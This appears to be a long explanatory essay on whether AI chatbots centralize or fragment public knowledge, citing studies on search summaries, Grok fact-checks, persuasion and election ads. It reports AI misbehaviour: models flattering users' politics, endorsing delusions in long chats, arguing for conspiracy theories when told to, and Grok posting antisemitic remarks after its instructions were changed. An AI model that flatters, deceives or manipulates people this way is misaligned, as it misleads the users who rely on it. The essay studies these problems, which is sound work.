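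The economist Noah Smith gives a different reason to expect convergence, in an essay republished by Asia Times. A Democrat who discusses politics mostly hears from other Democrats, but a model learns from text by people in both parties, so talking to it is more like talking to the average American. Smith expects its answers to be closer to the views of a silent majority than to those of the people who shout on social media.

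Smith and Williams would predict different chatbot answers on any subject where the public and the experts disagree. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88 percent of American scientists said genetically modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. A chatbot that reflected average opinion would cast doubt on their safety. Chatbots generally answer that the approved ones are safe, which fits Williams's account better than Smith's.

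### Similar models from similar text

The Argument gives two reasons to expect the leading models to resemble one another. Their developers hire from the same few thousand researchers, who move between companies and take their methods with them. The companies also train their models on overlapping text. In one collection that both Google and Meta used, the largest sources were Google Patents, Wikipedia, the document-sharing site Scribd, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals.

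This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A 2023 Washington Post analysis of that collection found that even the largest source, Google Patents, supplied less than 0.5% of the text. The rest came from millions of other sites, including personal blogs and extremist forums. The collection also dates from 2019, and developers now disclose much less about their training data. Established publishers probably make up a larger share of the training text than of most people's reading, but the text alone doesn't explain why chatbots so rarely sound like the forums.

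Post-training explains more of it. After a model has learned from its text collection, developers shape its answers, partly by having people rate them and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. According to The Argument, developers train models at this stage to follow expert consensus and avoid fringe positions. Williams thinks they have a commercial reason to do so. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) explains it with the example of a law firm, which will not pay for a model that gets case law wrong, even if the model is entertaining. A social media company earns money from attention, so a false post that holds attention costs it nothing. A developer could in principle sell an accurate model to law firms and a flattering one to everybody else, but Vox's writer thinks this would be hard to do without making the model less useful.

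*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know into something usable. When a drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price of flour rises, and a baker can respond to the price without hearing about the drought. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning that nobody can recover all the facts behind it from the price alone. Before 2008, central banks watched a few summary figures for the whole economy and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

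Developers train language models to do well on average, so the models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training text and least accurate about rare or new ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 documents about a medical treatment call it useless and 5 call it effective. Someone who reads ten of them at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that favors the treatment. Someone who asks a model that always gives the most likely answer won't see the favorable view unless she asks for the minority position. Missing that view helps her if the 5 documents are quackery, but not if they are the first reports of a real discovery.

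Farrell and his co-authors do not conclude that models must make culture more uniform. Developers could, for instance, build systems in which models with different perspectives argue with one another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that the companies' authority depends partly on cost. If small, cheap models can do most of what large ones do, control will be less centralized.

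They also use the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago to explain why people fight over summaries. Merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good wheat with poor until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organize against rules that looked technical. Publicists now have a similar reason to study which sources chatbots rely on. Vox reports that people already fill online forums with product plugs so that chatbots will repeat them.

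### One answer in place of ten links

Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results, are the best test of whether people accept one answer instead of visiting sources. By mid-2026 they appeared on about 40 percent of American Google searches, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026).

The Argument cites a Pew study of browsing in March 2025. People were about half as likely to click on a link when a Google results page had an AI summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of the pages with a summary and 16 percent of those without. But Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a sentence or two can settle, and people might have stopped after those searches anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) partly deals with this problem by allowing for differences between users and between types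 of search, and it still found fewer clicks and more ended sessions. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits.

An experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen gives firmer evidence. The Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* describes how they recruited more than 1,000 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed AI summaries from search results. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell. The paper's first version put the drop at 38 percent, and its June revision put it at 39.8 percent. Clicks on advertisements did not change, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. A second randomized experiment in 2026 also found that clicks on ordinary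 results fell by about 40 percent.

If summaries appear on 40 percent of searches and cut clicks from those searches by 40 percent, they remove about 16 percent of all clicks from Google to other sites. This assumes that the affected searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks per search as the rest.

These results show that people visit fewer sources, but not necessarily that they compare fewer. In Agarwal and Sen's data, 54 percent of searches without a summary ended without a click, compared with 72 percent of searches with one. So in more than half of searches, a summary would have had no visit to replace. Many of the other searches probably led to a single page, and a summary of five pages may well contain more viewpoints than the first search result.

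An experiment at The Washington Post supports this possibility. In the autumn of 2024, the newspaper randomly gave some of the people who searched its site an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five of its articles. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), which analyzed 37,561 of these readers, AI search spread their collective attention more widely and also increased the information they had in common. Both effects can occur together. Suppose six of ten readers used to open the most popular article and the other four each opened a different one, making the effective number of articles 2.5. If all ten now read an answer drawn equally from five articles, that number rises to 5, although everyone has read the same thing. All the articles came from one newspaper, so the experiment can't show what happens when an answer combines publishers who disagree.

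Replacing search with a chatbot does not seem to leave people less informed either. In a British experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to investigate political topics with a chatbot or with an ordinary internet search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) gives the result in its title. Participants had been told to do research, though, and most people who type a question into Google are not trying very hard. (Pew also found that most Americans who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them.)

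The bigger danger may be to the sources. When publishers lose visitors, they lose the money that pays for the reporting the summaries depend on. Since August 31, 2026, any website has been able to withdraw from AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. But if one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write the summary from its competitors' articles, so the newspaper gives up the few clicks it got as a cited source and gets little in return. Each newspaper therefore has a reason to stay, even though all of them might be better off if they left together.

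### Asking Grok

On X, people consult chatbots in public, so researchers can study both the questions and the answers. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a post, made between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply. The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren 2026) describes a later version of the paper that used 188 posts.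 In that version, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent).

We can use these figures to roughly check the claim that different models amount to one source. If we treat the rate of agreement as a similarity score, two equally used bots that agree 52.6 percent of the time count as 1.3 effective sources. By the same calculation, two human fact-checkers who agree 64 percent of the time count as only 1.2. On this evidence, Grok and Perplexity were no more alike than two human fact-checkers, although the two comparisons used different sets of posts. Two sources can also agree because both are right, without one having copied the other.

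The bots seem to agree more when they give definite verdicts. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and gave Perplexity a sample of the disputed claims. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. The results probably differ from the earlier study's partly because this sample left out many of the doubtful cases. Models had also improved.

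How people use the bot matters as much as how accurate it is. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10 percent offered no evidence. A user who accepts an answer with no source or link is relying on Grok's word, as Zagzebski's driver relies on the satnav. Wack and Warren did not observe how many users accepted the answers, but they suspect that some had tagged the bot only to mock the person who wrote the post.

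Grok may also be displacing a more decentralized system. In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note. It typically answered within a minute, whereas the typical visible note appeared more than seven hours after somebody had first asked Grok. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the following three months, the program had fewer contributors, notes and ratings than they had projected. Something else may have changed on X at the same time, so this does not prove that Grok was responsible. If it was, one company's model took over work that thousands of people had been doing, which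 is centralization even if the model does the work better.

The program had a serious gap, however, because its rules never let a note appear publicly if it confirms that a post is accurate. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51 percent of the time. People apparently doubt true claims about as often as false ones, and before chatbots they had few places to ask.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Yet Grok was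 more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate, so its answers often contradicted its users' own side.

Breaking news is the hardest case because there is not yet a consensus for a model to learn. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties with claims about the fighting that June. In 2026 the British charity Full Fact began putting claims to several chatbots just before it published its own checks. Some chatbots wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel, and some accepted AI-generated political banners as real. But models with good search tools can do very well on ordinary news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February with 2,100 questions about that day's BBC stories. The best answered about 95 percent correctly.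 The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false assumption, as misinformed people's questions often do.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* tested the forecast on political opinions in March 2026. He used tens of thousands of responses to the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, on policy and on social and political beliefs, including conspiracy theories. He had already used the survey to show that people who post on social media are more likely than others to hold radical views on either side. He then examined where conversations about the same subjects led with four chatbots: Grok, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

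All four chatbots steered users away from the extremes. Grok's answers leaned to the center-right, which would push most people rightward but moderate a committed conservative. The other three leaned to the center-left, by similar amounts. The result held when the chatbots had information about users' politics and could have flattered them. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, claims that people who post on social media endorse more often than the public does.

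If conservatives and liberals use different chatbots, their opinions could converge on two centers instead of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opinions run from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, that Grok's answers sit at 60 and GPT's at 40, and that a month of conversations moves each user a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's position. A conservative at 90 who uses Grok moves to 87, and a radical at 10 who uses GPT moves to 13, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 74. But two neighbors who both start at 50 move to 51 and 49 if one uses Grok and the other GPT. If this went on for years, and conservatives kept choosing Grok and liberals its rivals, the country would settle into two camps 20 points apart. It would be far less polarized than before at the extremes and a little more so in the middle.

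However, the test measured only the chatbots' answers, not people's opinions before and after reading them, so we don't know whether a user at 90 would move to 87, argue with the chatbot, or close the window. It also used a pollster's questions. A chatbot may give a balanced summary when asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage, but it will give the best arguments against raising it if a user asks for those. And the models change every few months, so a developer could shift the result at any time. The test is good evidence for the third step of the argument, that the companies have trained their models to give moderate answers, but only indirect evidence for the last step.

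### Changing minds by conversation

The best evidence that chatbots can change beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. Each participant then had a short conversation with GPT-4. In some conversations, the model was given the participant's reasons and tried to change their mind about the theory. The other conversations were about something unrelated. Among participants who discussed the theory, confidence in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 percent sure to about 64 percent, which is a large change for one conversation, but they would still think the theory was probably true.

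Follow-up studies in 2025 suggest why this worked. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared. In another experiment, participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI. People seem to have responded to the arguments rather than to the AI's authority. This supports Williams's claim that chatbots can spread expert knowledge, but it also means that people were not really deferring to the AI. If someone gives up a theory about the moon landings because the shadows in the photographs have been explained to her, she has her own reason for changing her mind and could explain it to a friend.

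The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In early 2026 Costello and a larger team asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. The model became much worse at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. A December 2025 study in Science, summarized in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), found that chatbots persuaded people best with arguments packed with information, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Conversation therefore does not favor the truth by itself, and whether chatbots draw people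 toward expert opinion depends heavily on what their developers have trained them to argue.

All these experiments assigned people to a conversation. Outside a study, a person who thinks the moon landings were faked may never ask a chatbot about them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will therefore mostly reinforce what people already do, because most of them follow little political news and large, lasting shifts in public opinion are rare. This argument may underestimate the effect of questions that come up by accident. Someone deciding on a child's vaccinations asks about side effects, and the answer may affect her view of doctors for years. Nobody has yet followed ordinary users long enough to know how often this happens.

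### Whose mainstream?

The forecasts all depend on there being a mainstream for models to represent, and critics can reasonably ask which people and texts it includes. The Argument recounts how the writer Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in several languages. The answers expressed liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly do not share them. In a conservative religious society, where these values are foreign, people who rely on such a chatbot may come to disagree with their neighbors more than before, even though the same answers could make beliefs more alike across the world.

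A model also represents some groups less accurately than others. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that in the test on BBC stories, the chatbots made noticeably more errors in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but much less text online than English. The test treated the BBC's account of each event as correct, which is sensible for dates and casualty figures but would be harder to defend for a judgment about who started a war.

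Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong, and that fewer people would look for their mistakes in a society that relied on them more heavily. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he compares chatbots to the official "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to the public. A bureau has a director and staff whom critics can name and question. When a chatbot reports what "experts" think, the choice of experts comes from its training text, the people who rated its answers and the pages its search tool found, and a user usually can't tell which of these was responsible.

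Experts and official bodies can also disagree. For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stated that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, under new political leadership, it changed its website to say that this claim was not based on evidence. The research had not changed, and medical associations objected strongly. A model trained to follow the research would still give the old answer, while one trained to follow government health agencies would give the new one. Both models could accurately be described as relying on authoritative sources.

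Some owners now openly choose the sources their AI services use. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written rival to Wikipedia, and an AI answer service inside Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Truth Social's users no longer have to leave the site to check a claim. If many people choose a chatbot for its sources, as earlier readers chose a Republican or a Democratic newspaper, each service could bring its own users closer together while the country stayed divided. For now this is mostly a possibility, because Grok, the best-known attempt at such a product, still gives the same answers as its rivals on many of the facts that its owner disputes.

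## The forecast that AI will decentralize authority

Grok's agreement with its rivals counts against the idea that partisan chatbots are already dividing the public, but AI could decentralize authority even without partisan chatbots. A single chatbot could tell users different things, because it adapts to what each seems to believe. Easily produced AI text and video could overwhelm editors and make people doubt real recordings. People could also use AI to check, challenge or bypass professionals. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

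### Chatbots that agree with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, comes largely from post-training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than other people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

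In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much models' political answers depend on who is asking. They gave six leading models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the models knew nothing about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed their answers much less, perhaps because the models had already assumed a similar user. When asked what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time.

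This is compatible with Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots moderate people's views even when they have information about users' politics. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot that shifts its answer from 40 to 60 for a conservative at 90 still pulls him toward the center. But he and a liberal now get different answers from the same product.

Few people announce their party before asking a question, so Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used scripted chats that were closer to ordinary conversation. In 7,500 chats with six systems, a user gradually revealed an opinion, asked a question about the topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 10 meant that it should be legal in all cases, and on climate change, 10 meant that the scientific consensus is right. An answer that described both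 sides without choosing one did not count as taking a position.

| System | Abortion answers that took a position (%) | Lowest and highest average abortion score, by user's politics | Climate score, strong skeptics | Climate score, users who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93 | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek | 24 | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral | 22 | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
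| Grok | 15 | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| Claude | 8 | Few answers | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Gemma | 0 | No answers | 9.47 | 10.00 |

On abortion, the answers depended on the user's politics and on the system. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. On climate change, the systems other than Grok gave nearly the same answer to everyone, although Gemma avoided taking a position with skeptics about half the time. Grok usually told skeptics that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and in about a quarter of its answers it took their side outright. The forecast that one system will give many versions of the facts therefore holds for Grok on climate change, but in most systems opinions varied rather than facts.

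Older models were less consistent about facts. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two of them gave more liberal answers to politicized factual questions when the user was female or Hispanic, and more conservative answers when the user was older. Studies of this kind mostly score the models' answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that these studies don't examine how people perceive the answers, so they can't show how much flattering answers change people's minds.

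### Memory, and learning from one's own audience

Chatbots increasingly store information about their users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared advice generated with and without information from those conversations. A stored profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45 percent more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33 percent more, but made no significant difference to the newer GPT 5.1. Explanations of political topics reflected users' views more closely only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students.

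Models could also diverge by learning from different users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports another experiment, in which about 89 percent of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot over a right-leaning one, while 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning bot.

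To see how such audiences might change a model, Törnberg and his co-authors trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback that was 90 percent Democratic for one copy and 90 percent Republican for the other. The copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions that sharply divide the parties, depending on the model. If we treat their rate of agreement as a similarity score, each pair counts as only 1.1 to 1.3 effective sources, even though the simulated audiences were probably far more lopsided than any real chatbot's.

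The gap could grow if the process repeated itself, with each model attracting more of the users it already suited. In the researchers' simulation, a model's political position *z* runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and each round of training changes it as follows:

new *z* = *z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*

Here *f* is the average opinion of the model's users, η is how strongly it learns from them, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the center. If the audience stays the same, the model stops moving at ηf/(η + λ). With the simulation's main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, an audience with an average opinion of 0.32 moves the model to 0.27. A rival model with the opposite audience would end up at −0.27, leaving the two 0.53 apart. If developers pulled back five times as hard, the gap would be 0.32. If both models learned from everyone's feedback, the gap would disappear.

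Pooling feedback also worked in a small test on a real model, where it cut the share of questions on which two copies disagreed from 32 to 4 percent. But competing companies have little reason to share feedback, and they disclose little about how they use it. This spiral remains a plausible mechanism that nobody has observed in the market.

### Delusions in long conversations

In extreme cases, a chatbot can help one person build a private version of reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people's conversations. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussion of whether the AI was sentient. Language Log cites such cases, popularly called "AI psychosis", as evidence against the view that chatbots spread expert opinion.

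In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to newer models and had another AI judge the replies. GPT-4o, the model in most of the original chats, showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 50 percent of the replies checked for it. The figure was 16 percent for GPT-5.4 and 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models did worse in longer conversations. When a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 percent after 350 earlier messages were added.

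A short test can therefore miss the problem. Most people who ask about a vaccine or an election don't send hundreds of messages first. The studies can't show how common these delusions are, because their participants had already been harmed. Someone with these delusions may have stopped listening to family and doctors, and so have fewer sources than before, even though his beliefs have moved away from everyone else's.

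### AI-made advertisements in two elections

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted that fake videos would deceive voters on a large scale. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that this had not happened and that politicians' own lies had mattered more. They argue that votes are hard to change. Across 40 field experiments, contacting voters and advertising to them had, on average, no effect on their choice of candidate in American general elections. One campaign showed 1.7 million people an average of 754 advertisements each and barely affected them.

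But 2024 was a poor test of AI advertising, because there was hardly any of it. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so the 2024 figure was about $60,000 at most. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the 2026 ads. PolitiFact describes a series of them showing a lifelike version of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, in events that never took place.

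Many viewers of political ads made with AI were not told that AI was used. In the spring, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 ads made at least partly with AI, 48 percent of which disclosed it. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project had found 220 by October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the videos had no disclosure. The true share without a disclosure is probably higher, because the project finds some of these ads by searching for disclaimers.

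Nobody has yet shown whether the ads changed votes. The older experiments give reason to doubt that they did, since an ad isn't more persuasive because it was cheap to make. The $187 million is also only about 1 percent of what all sides spent on the 2024 elections.

The ads may do more damage to people's trust in real recordings. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting his opponent, Kamala Harris, was an AI fake, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council 2024). Simon and Altay cite research covering 40 countries in which people were good at telling true news from false but too skeptical of the true stories. Large numbers of fakes could make people even more skeptical. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nate Persily tells Axios that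 Americans are already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse.

If a photograph no longer proves much by itself, viewers have to ask who took it, as Johns's seventeenth-century readers had to ask who had printed a book. That could strengthen careful publishers. The Texas Tribune (2026) bans AI-made news photographs except when they are the subject of a story, in which case it watermarks them. Legislators have also tightened the rules, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with laws on AI-made media that cover political advertising. But a publisher can settle a dispute only among people who trust it, and few American news organizations have the trust of both parties.

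### The flood at arXiv

Scientific publishing shows more clearly what happens to a gatekeeper when submissions surge. arXiv is a free server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like genuine research, but they don't check whether it is correct. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October.

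The cap affects only the most prolific submitters. Suppose 950 people submit one paper each in a month and 50 submit four each. A limit of two would remove 100 of the 1,150 papers, or 9 percent. Submissions had been doubling every two years, or growing about 3 percent a month, so three months of growth would replace those papers. Coauthors may also have taken turns submitting to stay under the cap. Submissions rose 4 percent in October, slightly more than the earlier monthly rate, so the cap had no visible effect on the total, though one month is too short to judge it.

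arXiv responded to the flood by becoming stricter. A year earlier, its computer science section had stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. An unknown researcher with a good survey of the field now needs approval from one gatekeeper to get past another. Readers may also become more selective. Someone with time for twenty papers a month could once choose them from 20,000 and now has to choose from 42,000, so she has more reason to rely on famous authors, well-known laboratories or an AI summary. More people can produce a paper, but it may be harder for a newcomer to find readers.

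### A diagnosis after 17 doctors

AI can also help people who doubt a professional. In 2023 the American television program *Today* reported on a mother who had taken her son to 17 doctors over three years for his chronic pain. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue attached to the spinal cord restricts its movement. A new neurosurgeon looked at the scans and confirmed the diagnosis, and the boy had surgery.

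ChatGPT let the mother propose a diagnosis that her doctors had missed, and gave her a reason to look for the right specialist. But a hospital had to produce the scan, and a surgeon had to examine it before anyone operated. Doctors accepted the diagnosis as authoritative only after one of them confirmed it. Newer models are much better at medicine, so there are probably many more such cases now. However, news reports are a biased sample, because they rarely cover parents who bring in a wrong diagnosis and lose a month pursuing it.

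This kind of help supports Page's prediction that experts will lose power as laypeople learn to check their claims. A patient who had asked a good chatbot about Raoult's second hydroxychloroquine study could have learned that it had no control group. But checking works only if people can tell when the chatbot is wrong. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* describes a study in which people used a model that gave wrong answers. Afterward, they were much less willing to say "I don't know", with the share falling from 44 to 3 percent. Their confidence rose from 40 to 76 percent, while their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent. They had come to depend on the model instead of their own judgment.

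### Who uses chatbots, and who trusts them

So far, few people deliberately use chatbots for politics. In surveys that CSIS collects, 9 percent of Americans planned to use one to research the midterms, 9 percent of Britons had used one for political information, and about one in ten Dutch people were likely to ask one for election advice. Only 4.5 percent of Britons had used one to help decide how to vote, though 14 percent were open to it.

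Many more people use AI for other factual questions. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 24 percent of respondents used AI every week to get information, compared with 6 percent for news. Half of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted the answers. Google says its AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, so many people read AI answers without choosing to consult a chatbot.

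People seem more suspicious of AI when they think about what others might do with it. In a Marist poll from March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85 percent of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Someone who distrusts AI-made campaign videos may still accept what ChatGPT says about a tax rule. Americans' choice of chatbot also varies by party. If Republicans and Democrats trust different chatbots, a single national figure for trust in AI would not show that division.

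### Many versions from a few companies

People who expect AI to centralize authority have a good reply to much of this, which is that most of these varied answers come from models that a few companies train. Those companies also decide when a model may agree with its users. In Timoneda's tests, all six systems adapted their answers to whether the user liked pineapple on pizza, but most did not adapt them on climate change. The systems evidently could agree with users, and their training determined on which topics they did.

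The reply is strongest on who controls distribution. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. The older version adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one adapted only to conservatives. An ordinary user could not easily have noticed this change, and Timoneda could not tell whether the company intended it.

The reply is less convincing on who can publish. A campaign may depend on a company's software to make a video, but the campaign decides what the video shows, and people can run open-weight models on their own machines. The reply also doesn't settle whom people believe. A chatbot that only repeats a conservative's own view of abortion back to him may make him more confident, but it was not the source of the view. The mother with the MRI notes got an idea from ChatGPT, but she relied on a surgeon for the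 decision.

It also leaves open how similar people's beliefs will become. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election and found that their answers tended toward the largest party's positions, but it did not measure what voters came to believe. Suppose everyone in a town with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives uses the same chatbot, which gives the two groups completely different answers about abortion but the same answer about climate change. If we count companies, the effective number of sources is 1 on both subjects. If we count answers, it is 2 on abortion and 1 on climate change. The company could change either answer for the whole town, but until it does, the neighbors may disagree about abortion as much as before.

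## How owners and governments steer what models say

A company can change how its chatbot answers a question about abortion by changing the text the model learns from, adjusting the model in post-training, rewriting its standing instructions, controlling which web pages it retrieves, or filtering its answers before users see them.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What outsiders can see | How quickly a change takes effect |
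|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and anyone who publishes a lot online | Very little, except in open collections | Months or longer |
| Post-training | The developer and the people who rate answers | Written rules, if the developer publishes them | Days or weeks |
| Standing instructions | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | The wording, if someone publishes or leaks it | Minutes |
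| Retrieved sources | Whoever runs the search tool, and the sites it finds | Links, when the answer includes them | Minutes |
| Output filters | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Refusals and vanishing answers | Minutes |

Training text is the slowest to change because leading models are so expensive to train that developers replace them only at long intervals, as Farrell and Shalizi note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Post-training needs much less material. Timoneda cites research in which models learned to follow instructions well from about 1,000 examples.

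The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An owner can change a whole service at once by editing it, much as the Nazis took over German radio in 1933 using the existing transmitters. Filters work just as quickly but are easier to notice. In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reported that it wrote several paragraphs about free speech in China, then deleted them and suggested talking about mathematics.

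### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI, the Musk company that built Grok, blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI called this the result of an "unauthorized modification". It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

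Musk prompted the next change after Grok told a user in June that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reports an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler".

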